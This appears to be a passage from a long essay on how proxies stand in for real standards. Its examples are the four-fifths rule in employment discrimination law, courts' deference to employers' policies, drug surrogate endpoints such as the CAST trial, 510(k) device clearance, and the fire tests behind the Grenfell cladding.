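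The procedure has also spread to claims about age, disability, family leave, housing and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). A court that abandons it for Title VII therefore has to decide what to do about the other claims. The same report says the Supreme Court turned down another direct challenge in late 2025, and Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reported that the justices refused again in October 2026.

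The need to help employees who lack direct evidence justifies requiring employers to explain their decisions. Once an employer has done so, the initial showing has served its purpose, and that need hardly justifies dismissing a claim because the employee has no comparator. *Aikens* made this point in 1983, and judges could follow it without overruling any precedent.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII also applies to employers who did not intend to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to hiring requirements that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the work. Congress wrote this principle, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. An employee has to show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, but the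 employee can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

Determining whether an employer discriminated takes an investigation, so officials needed a way to decide which employers to investigate. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5, and the employer would have to hire 48% of the women to reach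 0.8.

The ratio does not account for the number of applicants, which matters a great deal. The last column below gives the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the employer made the same number of hires by drawing names at random.

| Applicants in each group | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Below four fifths? | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) | 0.67 | Yes | 100% |
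| 10 | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | 0.50 | Yes | 37% |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) | 0.50 | Yes | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 5,000 (50%) | 0.83 | No | Practically zero |

The smallest employer cannot satisfy the rule because it has five jobs to fill from five men and five women, and any split leaves one sex's hiring rate below four fifths of the other's. The largest employer satisfies it comfortably, although chance cannot explain the gap between its hiring rates for men and women, and a thousand more women would have jobs if it hired them at the men's rate.

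A significance test would correct both errors, but with 100,000 applicants in each group, it would also flag hiring rates of 60% and 59%, a difference that may not matter much in practice. The ratio also depends on whether passes or failures are counted. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass an exam, the ratio is 0.84 and the exam clears the threshold, even though women fail it four times as often as men.

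The agencies knew about the problem of sample size. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The agencies called the ratio a rule of thumb, and in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that the courts had treated it as no more than that. In Schauer's terms it was never really a rule, since officials could set it aside when it produced an absurd result.

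Even a perfectly reliable measure of disparity would not answer Burrows's question. An employer who hired by lottery would tend to have a ratio close to 1 in a large applicant pool, even though a lottery does not assess anything the job requires. A demanding but relevant test might produce a ratio of 0.7 and still be lawful.

New York City reused the calculation for hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores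 above the median.

The city adopted the ratio but not the four-fifths threshold. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 meets the audit requirement as long as the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply to its use. This avoids turning four fifths into a pass mark, but makes it easy for a buyer to mistake "audited for bias" for "unbiased". The audit does not have to examine whether the software picks people who can do the job, and it leaves out age and disability.

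The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, took the view that the EEOC's guidelines hold employers liable for effects alone, whatever their likely intent, and push them towards decisions based on race, according to Knappenberger (2026), *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not repeal the 1991 statute or New York's law. But the Supreme Court had agreed to consider disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case that could affect employment law, according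 to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is to Burrows's underlying standard and has little to do with the faults in the arithmetic. The office thinks a disparity matters only as a sign of probable intent, while Burrows thinks an unnecessary barrier is wrong in itself. Improving the ratio could not settle that disagreement. The office would also presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. An employer could then often rely on having a conventional test without showing that it predicts anything.

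### Personnel policies as evidence of fairness

None of the main federal discrimination statutes expressly requires a company to have a grievance procedure, a diversity office or a written discipline policy. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue in *When organizations rule* that judges nevertheless came to infer from such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that organizations help determine the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

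When a statute is vague, employers cannot be sure what will satisfy it, so they create policies and offices to show that they are paying attention to the law. These spread from company to company until people expect any well-run employer to have them. Employers' lawyers then point to the policies in court, and judges, many of whom have led or represented large organizations, accept them as signs of good faith. A company can improve on this proxy for compliance without changing how its managers treat anyone.

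To test the theory, the researchers took a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, roughly one in fifty of those they found in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of structure. They recorded "deference" if the judge used a structure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, called it adequate despite plain evidence to the contrary, or admitted its faults and relied on it anyway. They did not record deference if the judge made even a minimal attempt to examine the structure.

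*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives examples of courts deferring to employers' procedures. In one, an appeals court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In another, a woman was supposed to report harassment first to the supervisor she was accusing. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

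Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it appeared in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Deference was also associated with defeat for employees. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. After the researchers adjusted for the type of case, the court, the year and characteristics of the employee, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds of such a victory. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would have had about a one in four chance. The fall was about 70% for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate, so an unexamined policy helped an employer nearly as much as one that had survived scrutiny.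 Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

These figures do not establish that deference caused the losses. A judge who has decided for the employer on other grounds may mention its policies to make the opinion more persuasive, and the students identified deference from the same opinions that announced the winner. Krieger and her co-authors acknowledge that they cannot observe how judges reason. They offer two arguments against the idea that judges were simply dressing up decisions they had already made:

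- The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it persisted in comparisons of opinions by the same judge.
- It was just as large in 450 opinions on employers' requests for summary judgment in cases of alleged intentional discrimination. Judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage, so the researchers doubt that many would do so deliberately.

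The first argument makes it unlikely that conservative judges account for the whole pattern, but neither argument rules out that a judge who found the employee's case weak was rationalizing. An experiment that Krieger and colleagues cite gives more direct support. Kaiser and colleagues (2013) found that white people and men who read about a company with diversity structures thought it fairer to minorities and women, even when the description included evidence that these groups had done badly there.

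Harassment cases need separate treatment because in 1998 the Supreme Court itself made complaint procedures relevant to an employer's liability. Judges in these cases have a legal reason to ask about the procedures, but not to assume that they work. The earlier paper found that judges deferred even more often in intentional discrimination cases, where they had no such instruction.

Some structures do reduce inequality. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in which companies accountable for specific goals, such as those in federal agreements with timetables for hiring and promotion, increased their numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's later book on the theory, likewise argues that managers' versions of compliance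 do not always harm equality, but that market pressures and legal habits often make them do so.

A judge has good reason to consider an employer's policies, provided that somebody checks how they are applied. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company cited its rule against employing relatives to defend its refusal to promote a woman whose husband also worked there. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to the woman until she complained, and would not have broken it by promoting her. It ruled in her favor. In a 1997 case, a school district cited its discipline policy to defend its dismissal of a teacher who alleged age discrimination. The judge checked the warnings the teacher had received, found that the district had followed its policy, and ruled for the district.

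## Drug and device approval: substitutes for proof of safety and benefit, 1976–2026

Researchers can test whether a drug prevents deaths by assigning patients at random to the drug or a placebo and counting the deaths in each group. But this can take thousands of patients and many years, and people who are ill now may not be able to wait.

Researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Cancer trials may measure tumour size, and heart trials may measure cholesterol or blood pressure. A regulator who approves a drug on such a measurement is using it as a proxy for the underlying standard, which is that the drug helps patients live longer or better lives.

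### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, a philosophical article on drug research, recounts the reasoning for treating them: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping, so a drug that suppressed them should prevent sudden deaths. The article also discusses the philosopher Holman's view that the drug industry's financial interests helped this reasoning win acceptance.

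*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with arrhythmias that cause extra heartbeats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to reduce deaths. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had checked whether they reduced deaths.

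The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors at 27 centres began assigning patients in June 1987, according to a copy of the trial's registry record on a site run by Veeva. They first gave each patient the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. This design favoured the surrogate, because the drugs had already reduced extra beats in every patient assigned.

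In April 1989 the organizers stopped the encainide and flecainide groups early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final figures cover an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

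About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or one additional death for every 21 people treated. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control. The investigators could not explain why. Moricizine stayed in the trial until 1991, and later results showed that it also increased the risk of death.

A review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors then applied the CAST result too broadly. The trial justified a warning against flecainide after a heart attack, but doctors also avoided the drug in people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

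### What a good surrogate has to do

In the month when the organizers stopped the two drugs, a statistics journal published *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), which set out when a surrogate's results could be trusted. Earlier definitions mostly required a close correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome. Under Prentice's stricter definition, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

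He wrote his conditions in terms of death rates over time. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* gives a simpler version, in which T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. P(T | S) is the probability of the true outcome for patients with a given surrogate result.

1. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate result tells us something about the patient's chances.
2. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Once we know the surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more.

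Fleming and DeMets summed up the difference between the two conditions in the phrase "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The first condition is easy to check, and extra heartbeats met it. The second requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The drugs tested in CAST failed it because they also affected the heart in another way that killed people.

Prentice applied the second condition to tumours. If researchers use a tumour's disappearance as a surrogate for survival, two treatments must give the same death rate among patients whose tumours disappeared, and also among patients whose tumours did not. A treatment with fatal side effects breaks the condition. So does one that often shrinks tumours without eliminating them, if the shrinkage helps people live longer.

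A surrogate that meets the conditions for one treatment may not meet them for another. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate in a comparison of two drugs that lower blood pressure, but useless in a trial of a cholesterol drug. The same limit on validity applied to blood tests for drivers. Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a surrogate would qualify. Showing that one does also requires trials that measure the true outcome, which researchers hoped to avoid by using a surrogate.

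### How a better marker can mean more deaths

An invented example shows how both facts behind the CAST drugs can be true and the conclusion false. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients do not. Frequent extra heartbeats raise a patient's risk of death by five percentage points. The drug stops them in 200 patients, which prevents 10 deaths. But its toxicity raises the risk of death for everyone who takes it by 1.5 percentage points, which causes 15 deaths, so five more patients die in the treated group than in the untreated group.

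| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 400 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 32 (8%) | 19 (9.5%) |
| Patients with few extra beats | 600 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 18 (3%) | 36 (4.5%) |
| All deaths | 50 | 55 |

The drug halves the number of patients with frequent extra beats, but five more people die. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A researcher who looked only at treated patients, or only at untreated ones, would find that those with few extra beats die much less often and might conclude that the marker works. Only a comparison of the two groups shows that patients with the same marker result die more often if they took the drug, so Prentice's second condition fails.

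Surrogates are tempting because they let a trial enroll far fewer patients. In this example, by a standard calculation, a trial needs about 80 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in extra beats, but about 31,000 in each for the same chance of detecting the five additional deaths. CAST detected the harm with 1,498 patients because the drugs were so dangerous, and it could have missed the effect of a drug that did a tenth as much harm.

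Toxicity is one cause of the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe two others in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. A separate factor, such as general fitness, may improve both the marker and survival, so that changing the marker alone does not improve survival. Or the drug may improve the marker in one set of patients while the marker matters for survival only in another.

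Surrogates can also make a good drug look useless. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon gamma in children with a rare immune disorder. The researchers first planned a short placebo comparison that would measure only whether the drug helped the children's cells kill bacteria, but they decided to count serious infections instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria.

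### Checking a surrogate against many trials

Because the second condition is hard to establish, statisticians now often collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. They express the result as R², which runs from 0 (the effect on the surrogate doesn't predict the effect on the outcome at all) to 1 (the prediction is perfect).

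*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates for breast cancer. The first is whether any cancer remains in the tissue that surgeons remove after a course of drugs. Patients with none left had less than half the usual rate of later relapse or death, so the marker is very informative about an individual patient. But across 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients, treatments that cleared the cancer from more patients did not reliably do more to prevent relapse (R² = 0.03). Critics fairly objected that the trials were few and compared very different treatments, but the individual-level result is still not a substitute for evidence about treatments.

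The second surrogate is how long patients survive without the disease coming back. In eight trials in one type of early breast cancer, it predicted treatment effects on overall survival well, with an R² of 0.85. It also gives results years sooner. About six years passed before a fifth of these patients had relapsed or died, and about thirteen before a fifth had died.

A surrogate that passes this check can become less reliable later, even if nobody tries to exploit it. In advanced bowel cancer, time until the disease progressed once predicted survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective treatments weakened the link, because patients' outcomes after progression now depend more on the treatments they receive next.

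### HIV: a marker that failed and one that held

HIV researchers tried two surrogates, and only the second was any good. The first was the number of CD4 cells, immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 large trials. The treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight of them, and the CD4 count improved in seven of those eight. It also improved in six of the eight trials in which the treatment did not help. As a test of whether a drug works, the count therefore had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 25%.

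In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they fell ill. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher but did not delay AIDS. In the group treated immediately, 95 people died, compared with 76 in the group that waited, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second surrogate was viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material (RNA) in the blood. In 1997 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether companies could use it as a basis for approval. Scientists from companies, universities and government had combined data on more than 5,000 patients from several trials. Patients whose viral load fell after treatment were less likely to become sicker or die, regardless of their previous treatment or how advanced their infection was. The committee accepted the measure.

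The drop in viral load had to last, though. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) called for results over about 24 weeks for a faster, provisional approval and at least 48 weeks for a regular one. The longer requirement addresses Fleming and DeMets's 1996 warning that new HIV drugs lowered viral load only briefly. Companies also still had to submit safety data, typically from 400 to 500 patients treated for six months, because viral load does not measure a drug's side effects.

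Viral load probably works better than the CD4 count because it measures the cause of the disease more directly. It has since become entrenched. By 2002 the FDA thought that trials measuring illness and death were neither necessary nor feasible for every new HIV drug, since treatment had made both much rarer. RAPS, a society for people who work on drug and device regulation, reports that the agency later told companies to skip provisional approval and apply for full approval on viral load alone. This entrenchment is well earned, but later HIV drugs are tested less directly for their effect on survival than the early ones were.

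### Accelerated approval

The provisional route for HIV drugs was one use of accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases and offer something existing treatments do not. The company may rely on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it must agree to run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw approval if those trials fail.

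Accelerated approval is an unusually honest use of a proxy because the law treats a pass as temporary. Whether it works depends on what happens after approval. Most of the evidence concerns cancer, which accounts for more than 80% of accelerated approvals, according to OncLive, a cancer news site.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). They had shown neither for 19, and the other seven had no results yet. OncLive gives 14% for approvals from 2008 to 2012, but that figure counts only longer survival.

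The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine received it without showing either benefit. Liu and his co-authors examined all 48 conversions to regular approval in the decade to 2023 and found that only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, and seven on how many tumours shrank. The FDA granted the remaining conversion even though the confirmatory trial was negative.

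In most of these cases, then, a second surrogate confirmed the first. Progression-free survival is often a better measure than shrinkage, and some patients value more time without their cancer growing for its own sake. But Buyse and colleagues report that progression-free survival has failed as a surrogate for overall survival in most solid tumours examined so far.

The 43% figure is an imperfect measure of whether the drugs work. A drug may extend survival even if its trial does not show this, because the trial may have been too small or patients in the comparison group may have switched to the new drug. It is also hard to recruit patients for a trial in which they might not get a drug their doctor can already prescribe, so companies often test the drug in patients at an earlier stage of the disease instead. In 30 of the 48 conversions to regular approval, the approved use differed from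 the original one.

Delay was a more practical problem. Regulations had long called for confirmatory trials to be underway when the FDA approved a drug, but FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference covered by RAPS that the agency "couldn't say no" to a company that had met the other criteria but had not started a trial. Removing a drug was also slow. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* describes officials trying privately to persuade companies to withdraw drugs themselves. BioPharma Dive reported that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was still on sale four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena in April 2023.

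By then Congress had passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which took effect on 29 December 2022 (Cooley, *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program*, 2023). Under the act, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose trial fails (AIS Health, *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It*). The FDA issued draft guidance on the new procedure in December 2024 (Al-Faruque, *Accelerated approval*, 2024).

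Liu et al. found that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. The reform should help with late or failed trials, but it does not require a confirmatory trial to measure survival or quality of life, so a company can still confirm one surrogate with another.

It also does not apply to the many drugs that never use accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on research finding that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for wider uses, based on surrogates. A company with a regular approval does not have the same duty to provide proof later.

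### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

Approval based on a surrogate requires the maker to measure something in patients, but most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market by a route that often requires no clinical trial. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the federal food and drug law.

Congress first required safety reviews for devices on a large scale in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Makers of the riskiest new devices would need premarket approval, which required reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective. But thousands of devices were already on sale, and hospitals could not do without them while the FDA reviewed each one, so Congress let them stay on the market. To stop their makers from gaining a monopoly, it also let competitors sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones.

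A maker finds an earlier device, called a predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. Under a definition Congress added in 1990, the new device must also use the same technology, or the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Once the FDA clears the new device, it can serve as a predicate for later ones.

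Devices can be cleared in a chain, where each need only resemble the one before it (its predicate). The first may be a device from before 1976 that nobody ever tested. Small losses in reliability can add up along the chain. If each new version fails 10% more often than its predicate, and reviewers don't notice so small a difference, the failure rate more than doubles after eight versions (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

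Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its ancestry included 95 devices over more than five decades. Several were early metal-on-metal hips that had gone out of use because so many patients needed repeat surgery. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years.

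The comparison is still sensible for many products. If hospitals have used a simple device safely for thirty years, a new device's close similarity to it is evidence that the new one is safe. But the maker has to show only the similarity, and nobody has to establish that the older device performed well.

### Medtronic v. Lohr

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a clearance proves. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after the wire connecting her pacemaker to her heart failed. She sued the maker, Medtronic, under Florida law for negligent design and manufacture. Medtronic replied that the federal device law prevented states from adding their own requirements, and that the FDA had cleared the wire through the 510(k) route in 1982.

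The Court let her claims proceed. It endorsed the lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had compared the wire with devices from before 1976 and had never required it to take a particular form for safety reasons. A device equivalent to a dangerous older one could be just as dangerous. According to the opinion, FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) review.

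In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court barred similar claims about a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had assessed that device's safety directly. Together the two rulings give a pass on the weaker test less legal weight than a pass on the stronger one, which is uncommon among the proxies described so far. A patient whose device had only a 510(k) clearance can therefore still ask a jury whether it was safe.

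Lohr's wire predated the 1990 definition, which does mention safety, so defenders of the 510(k) route consider the Court's description out of date. They have a good point about devices with new technology, but the definition still compares a device's safety with that of its predicate, whose own safety may be unproven.

### The attempt to replace the 510(k) route

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the process could not become a real assessment of safety and effectiveness as long as the test was equivalence to an earlier device. The report advised the FDA to stop trying to improve the process and to develop a replacement that would assess devices before sale and keep monitoring them afterwards.

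The committee stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. It lacked the evidence to know whether they were, because the FDA had no reliable system for tracking how devices performed in use. That left the agency in much the same position as the regulator in the earlier example of the 1,000 products.

The FDA rejected the main recommendation as soon as the report appeared. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not think the process should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. Device makers also defended the process, arguing that it let useful improvements reach patients quickly and that serious recalls were rare relative to the number of devices cleared.

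Substantial equivalence was hard to replace partly because the committee had not designed an alternative. When the Supreme Court gave up its two-part test for informants, judges could go back to "probable cause", which was already in the Constitution. Device law also had a direct standard, premarket approval, but the FDA could not give a 1,200-hour review to each of the thousands of devices it clears every year. Substantial equivalence is also written into statute, so only Congress could remove it.

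The agency has made smaller changes instead. In 2018 it announced that almost a fifth of new clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it proposed to push makers towards newer ones. A newer predicate may still belong to an old chain, which limits the effect of this change. In 2019 the agency opened an optional route for some well-understood types of device, in which makers can test against performance levels published by the FDA instead of comparing the device directly with a predicate. This is closer to what the Institute of Medicine wanted, although the FDA still legally clears these devices by finding them substantially equivalent.

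In September 2023 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance asking device makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or recalls caused by their design. The statute excludes a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but a device its maker recalled voluntarily can remain eligible.

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of medical software that uses AI had passed 1,200 entries, the great majority cleared through the 510(k) route by comparison with an earlier product. Congress had still not replaced substantial equivalence as the test for clearance. The fees that pay for much of the FDA's device review are authorized until September 2027, and lawmakers have used past renewals to amend device law.

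## Fire tests, emissions tests and credit ratings, 1975–2026

Congress wrote the main test for medical devices into a statute. In 1985, England instead kept the requirement in its building law and moved the tests into guidance that builders were free to ignore. Most builders followed the guidance and stopped asking whether they met the requirement itself.

### External walls and Class 0

The Building Regulations 1985 replaced technical rules with general requirements and were 25 pages long, down from 306 in the 1976 version. Under requirement B4(1), which covered cladding, a building's external walls had to "offer adequate resistance to the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position.

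Nobody can burn a finished tower block to check whether it meets the fire requirements, so the UK government published Approved Document B, which described ways of building that the government thought would satisfy them. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations could cite compliance with this guidance as evidence in his favour. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a block of flats in west London. Its *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concludes that designers and contractors came to treat the guidance as a "de facto prescriptive code".

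For the outer surface of tall buildings, the guidance asked for a Class 0 rating, which a product could earn by passing two laboratory tests. In one, technicians heat the face of a sample 225 millimetres square and measure the temperature of the gases in a chimney above it. In the other, they expose a longer sample to a radiant panel and a small flame, and the fire may not spread more than 165 millimetres along the surface in ten minutes. Both tests are mainly for indoor wall and ceiling linings. Anthony Burd, who had worked on the guidance as an official, could not tell the Inquiry why the government used the rating outdoors.

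The panels on Grenfell Tower had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In the chimney test, the aluminium can shield the plastic, which melts and runs off without catching fire. The regulations of the 1970s had made clear that a surface had to pass together with whatever was bonded beneath it, but the 1985 guidance left that out.

From 2000 the guidance also mentioned a second route, a large-scale test that became the British Standard BS 8414. Technicians build a wall at least eight metres high and light a stack of timber in an opening at its foot, to imitate a fire coming out of a window. The wall fails if the temperature five metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for 30 seconds within 15 minutes. The test covers the whole wall, so it is a much better proxy than Class 0, but the researchers who set its pass mark could not explain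 to the Inquiry how they had arrived at the numbers. The Inquiry suspected that they had simply agreed on them in discussion.

### Warnings from 1991 to 2002

In April 1991 a fire climbed the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool with new Class 0 cladding made of glass-reinforced plastic. Everyone escaped. Investigators from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, blamed the lack of barriers in the gap behind the panels. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, they had probably taken "Class 0" to mean that the panels could not burn, and so never considered whether the panels had fed the fire.

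BRE's Raymond Connolly then tested ten cladding systems on a nine-metre rig. Eight used a Class 0 plastic sheet, and flames spread widely on nearly all of these, often to the top. He reported in 1994 that the small tests did not reflect the hazard of a full-scale wall, but the government left Class 0 in its guidance.

One person died in 1999 when fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a tower block in Scotland. A parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding either be non-combustible or pass the large-scale test. It added that the country should not wait for a fire that killed many people before taking reasonable precautions. Officials advised the minister on the large-scale test but did not tell him that the committee wanted any cladding that had not passed it to be non-combustible. The next edition of the guidance kept Class 0 and offered the large-scale test as an alternative.

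The clearest warning came from tests that the government commissioned in 2001 and 2002. BRE tested eleven products sold as Class 0, and only four met the standard. One of those four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. In the large-scale test, a wall made with it exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff put the fire out.

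A product that was plainly unfit for a tower block had thus met the Class 0 standard. Burd and his colleague Brian Martin told the Inquiry that they thought such panels would breach requirement B4(1) on a tall building, although the guidance they worked on appeared to allow the panels. The government did not warn the industry, and the results stayed unpublished until after the Inquiry had begun. The 2006 edition of the guidance dropped a warning that combustible cladding could be dangerous even when its surface met the Class 0 standard.

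A favourable test had also become easier to find, because from 2002 a product could qualify through either Class 0 or the European Class B. Research for the government had found that four of 35 products that met Class 0 fell short of Class B, one of them by three grades.

### What manufacturers did with the tests

Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to a wall or hang them as folded "cassettes", as they did on Grenfell Tower. The cassettes performed far worse in European fire tests. Arconic did not give those results to the body that certified the panels for the British market, which stated in its 2008 certificate that they could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. The Inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from 2005 until after the fire.

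Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed a large-scale test in early 2014. It passed a second test after adding fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall, but the published test report did not mention them. The Inquiry called this part of a dishonest scheme and found BRE, by then a private company, complicit in it.

Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the tower's walls, relied for years on a single large-scale fire test that it passed in 2005. The result of such a test applies only to the exact wall tested, but Kingspan presented its product as suitable for tall buildings in general. It kept doing so after it had changed the product and after other walls containing it had failed badly. Kingspan has since apologized for past failings but denies that its product caused the tragedy. Arconic rejects the claim that it sold an unsafe product.

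Manufacturers chose what to build on the rig, and buyers rarely saw the full report, so the better test gave less protection than it was designed to give.

### What replaced Class 0

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. Most materials must now meet European Class A1 or A2. One of the tests for these classes burns a powdered sample in oxygen, so a metal skin cannot protect the material beneath it. Class A2 materials may release at most 3 megajoules per kilogram in this test, and polyethylene releases about 46. The test is still a proxy, and it rules out some walls that might resist fire well, but it is much harder to pass with a dangerous panel.

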